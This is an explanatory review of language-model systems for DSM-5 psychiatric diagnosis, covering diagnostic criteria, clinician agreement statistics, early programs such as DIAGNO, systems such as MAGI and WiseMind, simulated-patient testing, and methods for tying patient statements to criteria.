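# Automated DSM-5 diagnosis by language models: evidence, audit trails and clinician review

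## What a DSM-5 diagnosis requires

Automated psychiatric diagnosis uses software to work out which mental disorder, if any, a person has. Recent systems rely on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can read and write ordinary language. The system interviews a patient or reads a transcript, compares the patient's statements with the official definitions of mental disorders, and proposes a diagnosis with a written justification. A clinician then reviews the proposal.

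The definitions usually come from the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes. The fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013, and a text revision, DSM-5-TR, followed in 2022. The manual matters so much because psychiatry has few simple tests. Christensen, in *Radical changes could be coming to ‘psychiatry’s bible’*, contrasts this with infection, where a blood test can identify the bacterium or virus responsible. The current edition defines more than 300 disorders, mostly by what patients report and clinicians observe.

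### How the manual defines a disorder

A typical DSM-5 definition lists symptoms with a minimum count, sets a minimum duration, requires that the symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, and includes one or more exclusion criteria. An exclusion criterion blocks the diagnosis if something else, such as a drug, a physical illness or another mental disorder, explains the symptoms. For example, someone with every listed symptom of depression does not qualify if a medication is producing them. The manual gives each criterion a letter, and a patient must meet all of them.

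In paraphrase, the criteria for major depressive disorder are:

- **A.** At least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, as a change from how the person functioned before. The five must include symptom 1 or symptom 2, and symptoms that clearly come from another medical condition do not count. The nine are (1) depressed mood most of the day, nearly every day; (2) a marked loss of interest or pleasure; (3) a significant change in weight or appetite; (4) too little or too much sleep; (5) agitation or slowed movement that other people can observe; (6) fatigue; (7) feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt; (8) trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding; and (9) recurrent thoughts of death, suicidal thoughts, a suicide plan or an attempt.
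- **B.** The symptoms cause clinically significant distress or impair social, occupational or other important functioning.
- **C.** The episode is not the physiological effect of a substance or another medical condition.
- **D.** Schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or another psychotic disorder does not explain the episode better.
- **E.** The person has never had a manic or hypomanic episode, meaning a distinct period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and high energy, hypomania being the milder form. Episodes that a substance or medical condition produced do not count.

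Criteria A to C for major depressive disorder define a major depressive episode, which also occurs in other disorders. Criteria D and E distinguish major depressive disorder from those others. Two patients who describe identical symptoms this month can therefore receive different diagnoses if one of them had a manic episode ten years ago.

Patients who meet Criterion A can also have very different symptoms. Any of 227 symptom combinations satisfies it, and two people can both qualify while sharing only one symptom.

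Generalized anxiety disorder has a longer time requirement and a shorter symptom list. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Generalized Anxiety Disorder Comparison* (2016), a table from the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health services, sets out the criteria of the fourth and fifth editions side by side. The DSM-5 version requires:

- **A.** Excessive anxiety and worry about a number of events or activities, on more days than not, for at least six months.
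- **B.** Difficulty controlling the worry.
- **C.** At least three of six accompanying symptoms, some of them present on more days than not over the six months: restlessness, tiring easily, poor concentration or the mind going blank, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep. A child needs only one, according to a note in the manual's own text, American Psychiatric Association's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2013).
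- **D.** Clinically significant distress or impairment.
- **E.** The disturbance is not the physiological effect of a substance or of a medical condition such as hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid).
- **F.** Another mental disorder does not explain the disturbance better. Worry about having panic attacks, for example, may belong to panic disorder.

The first three letters are the same in both editions. The last three changed places:

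| Condition | DSM-IV letter | DSM-5 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Distress or impairment | E | D |
| Substance or medical condition | F | E |
| Another mental disorder | D | F |

A justification that cites "criterion D" for generalized anxiety is therefore ambiguous unless it names the edition. The wording also changed. DSM-IV ruled out the diagnosis when the disturbance occurred only during a mood disorder, such as an episode of depression. DSM-5 has no such automatic bar, so a clinician must decide under criterion F whether the depression better explains the worry.

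Larger changes may follow. On January 28, 2026, the American Psychiatric Association (APA) released five papers proposing a new model for the manual (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026) lists the plan's four domains: contextual factors, diagnoses, biomarkers (measurable biological signs) and features that cut across diagnoses. The APA also wants to allow less specific labels. Christensen gives the example of an emergency doctor who has 15 minutes with a patient and feels compelled to pick a precise diagnosis even though the picture is unclear.

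KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reported that the new manual would be an online "living document" with no strict timeline, and that the APA had not settled on a name. However, Christensen calls it the Diagnostic Science Manual, and Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled* calls it the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. DSM-5-TR remains in use, and in October 2026 Mirhom's *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* still debated what the next update should add to it.

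### What the clinician adds

A patient's answers alone cannot settle every DSM-5 criterion. Symptom 5 of depression requires agitation or slowing that other people can see, and a written transcript does not capture how a person moves. Criterion E, which excludes patients who have ever had a manic or hypomanic episode, requires a lifetime history. A patient who is now depressed may not remember an earlier hypomanic period, or may remember it as a good month, and a relative may describe it differently. Ruling out medical conditions and substances as causes can require a thyroid test, a drug screen or a list of current medications.

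Clinicians must also judge whether distress or impairment is "clinically significant", since the manual sets no numerical threshold for either. The manual cautions that grief, financial ruin or serious illness can produce many of the same symptoms as depression. The clinician has to decide whether a depressive episode is present in addition to the expected reaction, considering the person's history and cultural norms for expressing distress.

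Diagnostic criteria are written for readers with clinical training. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, asked language models to translate criteria for mood disorders into formal logic. They used the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, but the same difficulty would arise with the DSM. The criteria refer to a "history of" certain mood episodes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took the phrase literally and wrote final rules that checked only the patient's past, not current symptoms. A clinician would consider both without being told to.

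Structured interviews reduce some of this variation by fixing the questions and the rules for moving between them. A widely used example is the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI), which covers the major psychiatric disorders and takes 15 to 30 minutes. *MAGI* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a decision tree in which each answer determines the next question. In its depression module, the interviewer moves from the duration of low mood (item A2b) to appetite (A3a) and sleep (A3b). These item numbers do not match the DSM's, in which sleep is symptom 4. The MINI makes it harder to forget a question, but someone must still decide whether an answer such as "I suppose I sleep badly" counts as a yes.

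### How often clinicians agree

If the criteria leave room for judgment, two clinicians may reach different diagnoses for the same patient. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of patients on whom the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree by chance, given how often each makes the diagnosis. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two clinicians each diagnose a disorder in 10 of every 100 patients, picked at random, they will agree on about 82 of the 100, nearly always because neither made the diagnosis, and their kappa will be about 0.

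The APA tested the reliability of the new criteria before publishing DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results from 11 academic centers. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and neither knew of any previous diagnosis. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. Clinicians interviewed as they normally would and then used a computerized checklist to record which criteria the patient met. The investigators calculated an intraclass kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but treats the two raters as interchangeable.

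| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Investigators' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | 0.68–0.88 | Very good |
| Posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | Very good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34–0.59 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder (one site) | 0.40 | 0.27–0.54 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 | Questionable |
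| Generalized anxiety disorder (one site) | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 | Questionable |

The kappa for major depression is low for such a common diagnosis, and it varied by site, from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA. In Houston, depression had an estimated prevalence of 36 percent and a kappa of 0.25, which implies that when one clinician diagnosed it, the other did so only about 52 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for PTSD at the same site is about 82 percent.

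To explain the disagreement between clinicians, the investigators point to the variety of patients who meet these criteria and to comorbidity, the presence of several disorders in one person. For example, one clinician may find full criteria for depression, generalized anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while a second may decide that PTSD accounts for all of the symptoms. The two then agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. Earlier DSM-IV trials had largely avoided this problem by selecting their patients carefully and using structured research interviews. The wording of the new edition does not seem to be the cause, since the investigators note that the depression diagnosis had not changed from DSM-IV and that the old and new criteria for generalized anxiety performed about equally well.

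Researchers already disagreed about how harshly to judge the numbers. Designers of the trials had proposed that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be "acceptable". Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who had led DSM-III, and his colleagues objected in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*. They considered at least 0.6 achievable in ordinary practice because their DSM-III trial had produced an overall kappa of 0.66 with a comparable test-retest design.

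The comparison is less direct than it looks because the DSM-III figure measured agreement on whether a patient had some disorder within a broad class, which is easier to agree on than a specific diagnosis, and the trial reported no confidence intervals. Still, few people defended the result for depression. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the APA's own journal, called it "obviously a problem". The investigators suggested that one assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses, because different informants and repeated interviews bring out new information. Any program trained on or scored against a single clinician's diagnosis of depression inherits this uncertainty.

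### Computer diagnosis before language models

In 1968 Spitzer and Jean Endicott tried to solve the reliability problem with DIAGNO, a computer program that turned a clinician's ratings of a patient into a diagnosis. They reasoned that some disagreement arises because clinicians combine the same observations differently, and that a program would eliminate this source of disagreement because the same data would always yield the same diagnosis.

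Spitzer and Endicott (1975), in *Computer Applications in Psychiatry*, show how the first version worked. It was a decision tree, a sequence of true-or-false tests in which each result ruled out some diagnoses and selected the next test. Decision 11 checked for psychosis, which required a score above 2 for delusions and hallucinations or one of several other combinations of scores. If the patient met that test, the program then tested for psychotic depression. For patients who met that test too, decision 13 used age, sex and previous hospital stays to choose the diagnosis. A woman over 45 or a man over 55 with no earlier hospitalization received the diagnosis "involutional reaction", and other patients received "psychotic depressive reaction". The program applied the "involutional reaction" label with perfect consistency, but psychiatrists have since abandoned it.

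Other researchers used statistics to calculate which diagnostic group a new patient most resembled, based on patients with known diagnoses. Spitzer and Endicott report a comparison in which the decision tree matched two statistical methods on patients similar to those in the original sample and outperformed them on patients from a new population. The tree's rules came from clinical reasoning, so there was no sample for them to overfit.

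The later versions performed about as well as the clinicians used for comparison, a modest standard. *DIAGNO II* reports that, across 100 patients, the program agreed with clinicians as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. DIAGNO III could choose among 79 diagnoses, assign several at once and list others "to be considered". *Can the Computer Assist Clinicians in Psychiatric Diagnosis?* reports that DIAGNO III agreed with the therapist on 65 of another 100 patients.

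All three versions depended on a person to observe the patient and convert the observations into codes. A few projects tried to avoid this. CASE, a system discussed in the American Journal of Psychiatry (1969), presented questions to patients without an interviewer and could branch to more detailed ones. PSYCHES accepted the narrative text of ordinary case records, but human coders had to translate that text for the computer, and Spitzer and Endicott judged the system too expensive for most large facilities.

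Language models do this translation themselves, whereas DIAGNO left it to clinicians. A patient can answer in their own words, and a system such as MAGI, which Bi and colleagues built around the MINI, judges whether the answer meets a criterion. It also links each judgment to the statement behind it, a step called evidence binding. Unlike DIAGNO, MAGI does not guarantee consistency. The same transcript can produce different answers on different runs because Bi and colleagues ran their diagnostic models at a setting that introduces some randomness.

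## Collecting the symptom evidence

A system can collect evidence by interviewing the patient or by reading an existing record, such as a transcript or clinical notes. Interviewing lets the system ask about symptoms the patient has not mentioned, which it cannot do when it has only the answers to someone else's questions. However, the wording of a question can influence the patient's answer.

### How MAGI conducts an interview

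Bi and colleagues published MAGI in April 2025. It turns the MINI into a program and divides the work among four software agents. Three collect the evidence, and the fourth uses it to propose a diagnosis.

The navigation agent orders the questions by following the MINI's branching rules. For example, any sign of suicidal thoughts leads to more detailed questions about self-harm, while a negative answer returns the interview to broader screening. If a participant changes the subject, the agent keeps the conversation on the current item until the participant answers it. Bi and colleagues separated this job from writing the questions so that a language model could not stray from the interview and skip an item.

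The question agent writes the messages the participant reads and adapts the wording to the conversation so far. To assess loss of interest, it might ask someone who has mentioned hobbies whether their favorite activities feel less rewarding, and someone else whether they still look forward to seeing friends. It also explains terms when a participant seems confused and offers reassurance when the replies suggest distress.

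The judgment agent compares each reply with the MINI's criterion and decides whether the reply settles the item. It accepts everyday phrases that mean the same as the clinical wording.

A hypothetical exchange about sleep, item A3b in the depression module, shows how the three work together:

1. The navigation agent finishes the appetite item (A3a) and opens A3b.
2. The question agent asks how the participant has been sleeping.
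3. The participant answers, "I suppose I sleep badly."
4. The judgment agent finds the answer unclear, because it does not say how often this happens.
5. The navigation agent keeps A3b open, and the question agent asks how many nights a week are bad.
6. If the participant says "almost every night", the judgment agent marks the criterion as met, and the navigation agent moves to the next item.
7. If five turns pass without a usable answer, the system offers two options, one in the MINI's exact words and one alternative, and asks which fits better.

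Errors can enter at several of these steps, as two of Bi and colleagues' examples show. In the first, the judgment agent accepts "I wake up panicking daily" as meeting the physical-symptom requirement for generalized anxiety. Panic is not one of the six accompanying symptoms in DSM-5. The statement may imply disturbed sleep, but it could also describe panic disorder or the nightmares of PTSD, so a clinician would probably ask another question before deciding.

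In the other example, the question agent tells a participant who worries about work every day that the pattern "aligns with what we call generalized anxiety". The participant now knows which disorder the system is considering before the interview is over. Some people will describe their remaining symptoms differently as a result, and the transcript will not show which answers changed.

### What a forced choice does to the evidence

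A participant may not give a clear answer about their sleep because it varies too much to summarize, or because they do not remember, do not understand the question, or do not want to discuss it. Each reason would mean something different to a clinician. Once the participant picks one of two options, the reason no longer affects the result.

The answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. A participant who accepts the MINI's wording after five failed attempts has only agreed to someone else's sentence, perhaps to move on, whereas one who says "I haven't slept through the night since March" has described the symptom in their own words.

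Forcing an unclear answer into a yes or no can decide a diagnosis. Suppose a patient clearly has four of the nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, and gives unclear answers about sleep. The patient meets Criterion A, which requires five symptoms, only if the sleep symptom is marked yes. The final count doesn't show that the answers about sleep were unclear.

Forcing the choice anyway is defensible, because an interview that let people leave items open might end without an answer about suicidal thoughts. The MINI itself requires yes-or-no answers, so human interviewers face the same problem. But a system could require every question to be asked and still store "unclear after five attempts" as a third result to pass on. MAGI's diagnosis agent is supposed to list sources of uncertainty for a clinician to review, and that list should include forced answers and the replies that came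 before them.

Bi and colleagues found that forced choices were most common at later items in the depression module and increased toward the end of the social anxiety module, at items F4 and F5. Participants may have been getting tired, or the later items may be harder to answer. In either case, the weaker evidence tends to come from these later items, so a clinician reviewing a MAGI record should look at them first.

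### How experts rated the interviews

Experts rated conversations from MAGI and four simpler systems on scales from 1 to 5. The "direct" system was instructed only to conduct a diagnostic interview. The "role-play" system was instructed to act as a board-certified psychiatrist, the "knowledge" system had DSM-5 criteria and related material, and the "MINI" system followed the decision tree without dividing the work as MAGI does.

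| Measure | Direct | Role-play | Knowledge | MINI | MAGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.506 | 3.438 | 3.544 | 3.519 | 3.576 |
| Accuracy | 3.463 | 3.438 | 3.506 | 3.475 | 3.503 |
| Completeness | 3.350 | 3.331 | 3.425 | 3.369 | 3.497 |
| Guidance | 3.294 | 3.244 | 3.325 | 3.313 | 3.460 |

MAGI has the highest score on three of the four measures, but most of the differences are small. Its largest lead over the next best system is 0.135 points, for guidance, which covers how well the interviewer steers the conversation. It leads by 0.072 on completeness, which the navigation agent is designed to protect. Bi and colleagues conclude that MAGI achieves "human-like competency", but the comparison did not include a human interviewer.

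The patients in this test also appear to have been simulated. The study collected 1,002 interviews through university mental health services, but used them to measure diagnostic accuracy. For the comparison of interviewers, Bi and colleagues cite ethical constraints and describe using language models to simulate participants with different mental illnesses. The ratings therefore reflect how MAGI handles a language model playing a patient, and give little information about how a distressed student responds to being kept on the same question for five turns.

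### Interviews with simulated patients

*Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) describes DSM5AgentFlow, a system in which language models play all three roles. A therapist agent asks the questions, a client agent answers according to a written profile, and a diagnostician agent reads the finished transcript and proposes a disorder with a justification.

The therapist works through the 23 items of the DSM-5 Level 1 Cross-Cutting Symptom Measure, a questionnaire clinicians use for a first screening. It rephrases each item as a conversational question, checks whether the reply addresses the item, and asks again if not. Its instructions forbid any diagnostic statement before the assessment is complete, which avoids the leading explanation that MAGI can give.

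However, the choice of questionnaire limits the evidence. The adult version asks about the past two weeks, so a patient could answer all 23 items without establishing that their worry has lasted six months, as generalized anxiety disorder requires, or that they have never had a manic episode. The interview would then meet the program's test for completeness but lack evidence needed for the diagnosis.

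Ozgun and colleagues generated 8,000 conversations, 2,000 with each of four models. The client profiles covered ten conditions, including depression, bipolar disorder, PTSD and schizophrenia, and varied in age, gender, life events and additional symptoms. No human patient took part. A language model also scored the conversations for coverage, clinical relevance, logical flow, justification and empathy. Accuracy measured whether the diagnostician identified the disorder in the client's profile.

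The published procedure assigns the same model to all three roles in a conversation, which makes the task easier than it would be with a person. If a model associates depression with certain phrases, it will tend to use them when it plays a depressed client and recognize them when it makes the diagnosis. A high score could reflect this shared vocabulary more than interviewing skill. The procedure also continues until the client has addressed every item. A model playing the client will eventually do so, but the procedure has no provision for patients who leave some items unanswered.

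WiseMind gives the interviewer more structure. Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *WiseMind*, converted DSM-5's decision paths for depressed, elevated and anxious mood into a graph, a network in which each node represents something the interviewer must establish. Two agents use it:

- The **Reasonable Mind Agent** looks up the relevant part of the graph after each message and chooses the next action. It can record a criterion as met or not met, ask for more detail, or register a contradiction.
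- The **Emotional Mind Agent** consults the same graph and turns that action into a question with a warm, nonjudgmental tone.

A separate layer screens each message for signs of self-harm before either agent responds. The contradiction option is useful because patients often contradict something they said earlier in an interview, and a system that can only mark criteria as met or not met has to choose between the two statements.

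Wu and colleagues built 192 patient profiles, three for each of 64 specific diagnoses in the graph, and ran 1,206 conversations between WiseMind and language models playing these patients. They also report 180 "real user" sessions, in which six evaluators with backgrounds in computing and human–computer interaction received simulated patients' biographies and retold them in their own words. The retelling added natural variation, such as omissions and digressions, but none of the evaluators were describing their own symptoms. The same six people also gave the ratings for helpfulness and empathy.

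WiseMind's first-choice diagnosis matched the profile in 85.6 percent of cases, 15 to 54 percentage points better than single-agent systems with access to similar knowledge. This is good evidence that the structure helps. The comparison with humans is much weaker. Wu and colleagues describe the result as approaching the performance reported for board-certified psychiatrists, but every test patient had a disorder from WiseMind's own graph and a correct diagnosis written in advance. Both conditions gave WiseMind an advantage that clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials did not have.

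Researchers have practical reasons to use simulated patients. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, which used an actor, notes that current regulations would have prohibited sending real patients' transcripts to commercial model providers. Simulation also lets developers test thousands of conversations, including ones about suicide, without exposing anyone to a faulty interviewer.

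The difficulty of the test then depends on how the developer configures the patient. The instructions reproduced in *PsyInterviewee* (2026) tell a model to act introverted and reserved, to give short or vague answers that may need a follow-up question, and to keep to three sentences per turn, but not to refuse every time. The model must also stay consistent with its profile and never turn an explicit negative into a positive. Real patients reverse their answers fairly often. Someone may deny drinking at the start of an interview and admit to it half an hour later, and testing a system only on consistent patients doesn't show how it handles such a reversal.

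*Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health* shows that studies with real participants are possible. Young people had a screening interview with a chatbot, a robot or a psychiatrist, and four specialists and trainees in child and adolescent psychiatry evaluated the videos. Nearly all of the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. However, one of the four experts supplied 51 of the 93 evaluations, so the result depends heavily on that person's standards. Favorable ratings also do not establish that the young people's answers were complete.

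### Reading an existing record

Other systems leave the interview to a clinician and analyze what the clinician collects. *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that researchers at Oxford and King's College London gave transcripts of psychiatric interviews to 11 language models. Some identified people at high risk of psychosis with about 80 percent accuracy. This approach fits easily into existing services because the patient still talks to a person. It also prevents the model from leading the patient toward an answer.

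The disadvantage of scoring finished interviews is that nobody can ask about missing information. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) describes a system that reads such interviews and scores the symptoms on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that rates each item from 0 to 3 depending on how many days the symptom was present. In one example, a participant mentions ups and downs, depression, money worries and having hit rock bottom. The system rates the evidence as sufficient and gives depressed mood a 3, meaning nearly every day, which matches the reference score. However, neither of the two passages it cites mentions a number of days. The participant's words strongly support low mood, but the system had to infer how often it occurred, which an interviewer could have asked.

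Missing information is an even bigger problem for exclusion criteria. If a transcript contains no mention of mania, the patient may never have had a manic episode, or the interviewer may never have asked about one. A system that assumes the answer is no will diagnose major depressive disorder in some people who have bipolar disorder. Clinical notes are also selective, since they contain what the clinician considered worth writing down. A clinician who had already settled on depression will probably have described its symptoms in the most detail.

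A third arrangement puts the automated interview before the appointment. The Korea Times (2026) describes an assistant from KAIST, a South Korean research university, and Gangnam Severance Hospital that asks patients about their symptoms and medical history. The results appear on a dashboard for the psychiatrist, who can then follow up on anything unclear. This works only if the dashboard also shows what the assistant didn't ask, because a psychiatrist who sees a list of symptoms may not realize that the patient was never asked about medication.

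### What text leaves out

Most of these systems work from text. A transcript omits how quickly someone speaks, how long they pause, whether their voice is flat, and how they move and look. Typed interviews lose more, since a person can revise an answer before sending it.

Some of this information bears directly on DSM-5 criteria, such as the visible agitation or slowing of depression and the rapid, hard-to-interrupt speech that is a sign of mania. Landon (2026), in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis*, reports that the speech of people with schizophrenia sounds subtly different from that of healthy people. Even a word-for-word transcript can omit this difference.

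*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* lists the same losses as a limitation. In that pilot study, ChatGPT scored ten simulated cases on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale from text transcripts alone. Human raters score the scale's items for slowed movement and agitation partly by watching the patient. ChatGPT had no access to movement, facial expression or tone of voice, so it could score those items only from what the conversation revealed.

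Clinicians record such observations in a mental status examination, a structured description of the patient's appearance, behavior, speech, mood and thinking. Current models seem particularly weak at this. In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from 1,193 anonymized psychiatric records covering 76 disorders and had language models carry out whole clinical encounters with them. The best model scored 37.28 percentage points below clinicians on objective psychiatric competence, and Yang and colleagues identify mental status assessment as a key bottleneck.

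Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale have tried giving a model video instead. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, their 2026 system combines their own software with Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes text, images and sound. The system analyzes the words, tone and behavior in recordings and writes a justification for its assessment. The patients in the recordings were actors portraying schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder of varying severity.

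The system and teams of psychiatrists rated each patient in ten areas: mood, appearance, behavior and cooperation, speech, perception, suicidal thoughts, delusions, obsessions and compulsions, coherence of thought, and speed of thought. The system's overall diagnostic assessment was close to the psychiatrists', but it made mistakes on appearance and subtle movements, two of the things that video is supposed to add. The overall assessment may have been close anyway because the spoken words carried most of the information, or because the actors made the disorders easy to recognize. Geekweek gives neither the number of recordings nor a measure of agreement, so it is hard to say how close the match was.

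The developers suggest that the system could help doctors without psychiatric training, such as a pediatrician in a remote area. It might well point out signs that such a doctor would miss, but the doctor would also be less able than a psychiatrist to notice when the system had misread a patient's movements.

Video may not be necessary for every patient. *Estimating presenteeism from repeated smartphone-based multimodal behavioral responses* examined a related question, how much health problems impair people who continue to work, and compared predictions from text alone with predictions that also used face and voice. The two usually agreed. Adding face and voice rarely overturned a confident prediction from text, and most of the changes were between neighboring categories. The psychiatrists who supplied the reference ratings also reported relying mainly on what people said to decide whether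 there was any impairment.

Face and voice data helped most when people spoke briefly and their condition was uncertain. Patients who say little because they are severely depressed may fit this description, but the study involved workers, so it cannot confirm this. Adding face and voice roughly doubled the processing time and storage for each clip and required participants to keep a camera on their faces. A developer could therefore start with text and request video only when the answers are too short to judge.

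## Tying patient statements to criteria

Once a system has a transcript, it has to link the patient's statements to the DSM-5 criteria. This step, called evidence binding, should include statements that contradict a judgment as well as those that support it. For the sleep symptom of depression, for example, the system would store its judgment with the patient's remarks about sleep. A clinician could then check whether the remarks justify the judgment.

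Binding patient statements to criteria lets a reviewer check whether a judgment is supported, meaning that the record contains enough evidence to justify it. A supported judgment may still fail to match the patient's actual condition. For example, a patient who hides heavy drinking gives the system good support for a false conclusion. A judgment can also be correct but unsupported, as when an interviewer never asks about sleep, the system records "no sleep disturbance", and the patient happens to sleep well.

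### Four tests for a quotation

A quotation can mention the right symptom without being evidence for the criterion. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe four tests that a statement must pass to count as evidence. They built the EviDial benchmark, a standard set of test cases, from interviews about depression.

- **Subject:** The statement is about the patient.
- **Time:** It concerns the period that the criterion covers.
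- **Scope:** It addresses what the criterion asks about.
- **Withdrawal:** The patient does not take it back later.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the tests with four remarks about sleep:

| Remark | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "My mother can't sleep at all" | Fails the subject test |
| "I had terrible insomnia in college" | Fails the time test |
| "I haven't been sleeping well this week" | Passes, and counts as evidence of poor sleep |
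| "Well, actually I meant last month" | Withdraws the previous remark |

The participant has mentioned sleep repeatedly, but after the fourth remark no usable evidence about it remains. A program that only searched for words about sleep would have found plenty of apparent evidence.

How recent an event must be to count depends on the criterion. Insomnia in college does not count toward a depressive episode this month, but a manic episode in college rules out major depressive disorder under criterion E. A system therefore has to keep old events, date each statement, and compare that date with the period each criterion covers.

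Software that reads medical records has long had to make similar distinctions. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) gives a model five labels for a condition mentioned in a record: present, absent, possible, hypothetical, and associated with someone else. The "hypothetical" label covers a case that is easy to miss in a psychiatric interview. A patient who says "If I lost this job I'd never sleep again" is describing a fear about their own sleep rather than a current symptom.

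### Silence and denial

Questionnaire scores often don't show whether a patient denied a symptom or nobody mentioned it. A model may score a sleep problem as zero because the patient said "I sleep fine" or because the transcript contains nothing about sleep.

A system can distinguish what a patient denies from what the record never mentions by having a separate value for silence. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), a study of hospital discharge summaries, instructs its models to answer "yes", "no" or "not documented", and to expect many "not documented" answers. A note that the patient denies alcohol use justifies a "no" for substance use, while a note that never mentions alcohol gets "not documented".

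How a model treats symptoms the patient never mentioned has a large effect on depression ratings. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 openly available models rate the same 189 interviews under several sets of instructions. Telling the models to rate any unmentioned symptom as absent lowered the median share of participants who screened positive by 27 percentage points, and the share fell for 10 of the 11 models.

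A symptom is harder to rule out than to confirm because most criteria cover several forms of a symptom. DSM-5's sleep symptom includes both insomnia and sleeping too much. "I lie awake until four every night" is enough to show a problem, but a patient who says "I have no trouble falling asleep" might still wake at three in the morning or sleep 12 hours a day. Ruling the symptom out requires evidence against every form of it for the whole period.

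*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) states the requirement as a general rule for language models. A model may give a definite "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. It must answer "unknown" if the evidence is complete only for another person, period or attribute. In DSM-5, this rule is hardest to meet for exclusion criteria such as the one for mania, which covers the patient's whole life.

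### Binding evidence before or after the verdict

A system can collect and test a patient's statements before judging whether a criterion is met, or it can reach a conclusion first and then attach quotations to it. The finished records may look identical. But each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so the evidence it writes down can influence the conclusion only if it comes first.

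*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to the design of PsyCIDRA, a system that interviews patients and proposes ICD-11 diagnoses. PsyCIDRA's report first assesses whether the interview contains enough data, then marks each piece of evidence as present, denied, unclear or unassessed. The "unassessed" label is particularly useful to clinicians because it shows them what the patient has not been asked about. The report then compares possible diagnoses, listing the supporting, conflicting and missing evidence for each. The proposed diagnoses come last, and that field can be left empty.

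On 81 simulated cases, PsyCIDRA's first choice matched the exact diagnostic code 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.9 percent for a system with simpler instructions. The two systems also differed in their tools and interviewing guidance, so the result does not show how much the order of the report contributed to the difference.

MAGI's diagnosis agent works in three phases. It translates each criterion into checks for the symptom, its timing and any exclusions, confirms that the symptoms together satisfy the DSM-5 definition, and then links its conclusions to the participant's statements (evidence binding). The diagnosis does draw on the interview, which the agent uses in the first phase. But a search for quotations that starts from a finished diagnosis will tend to find supporting ones, and nothing in the last phase requires the agent to look for statements that contradict the diagnosis.

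Bi and colleagues print part of one such record, for a participant with a diagnosis of generalized anxiety. Several of its links fail the scope test:

- **Criterion A:** The record cites worry "every few days" and concludes that it meets the six-month requirement through "cumulative frequency analysis". Every few days is less often than the criterion's "more days than not", and how often someone worries does not establish how long the pattern has lasted.
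- **Criterion C:** The record counts stomach spasms as muscle tension, and also cites nightmares and fatigue. Without the spasms, at most two of the required three symptoms remain.
- **Criterion E:** The record uses this letter for functional impairment, which follows DSM-IV and not DSM-5.

The full record linked its conclusions to 11 parts of the conversation, and the parts not printed may fill these gaps. Still, the printed version has a quotation beside every listed criterion, so someone skimming it could easily assume that the diagnosis was well supported, and the quotations are useful only if someone applies the tests to them.

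### How much evidence the interviews contain

Xu and colleagues used their tests to measure how often an interview contains enough evidence to judge a symptom at all. They divided the material into cells, each consisting of one participant and one symptom. The main analysis covers 343 participants with eight symptoms each, for 2,744 cells. The participants come from two collections:

- **PDCH** contributes 72 people who had psychiatric interviews at a Chinese hospital. Their symptom scores come from the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale.
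- **E-DAIC** contributes 271 people who had English-language interviews about psychological distress. Their scores come from the PHQ-8.

EviDial assigns each cell one of four evidence states. The state depends on which statements pass the tests and which answers (symptom present or not present) those statements allow.

| State | Statements that pass | Answers they allow | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
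| Absent | None | Not applicable | 42.6% |
| Partial | At least one | Both remain possible | 40.2% |
| Conflicting | At least one | Neither, because they contradict each other | 0% |
| Sufficient | At least one | Exactly one | 17.1% |

The absent and partial states together make up 82.8 percent of cells, so for most combinations of participant and symptom, the transcript did not contain enough evidence to justify any answer. EviDial also sets a lower threshold for symptoms than DSM-5 does. It counts a symptom as present if its score is above zero, and on the PHQ-8 a score of 1 means only several days in the past two weeks. DSM-5 requires depressed mood to be present nearly every day.

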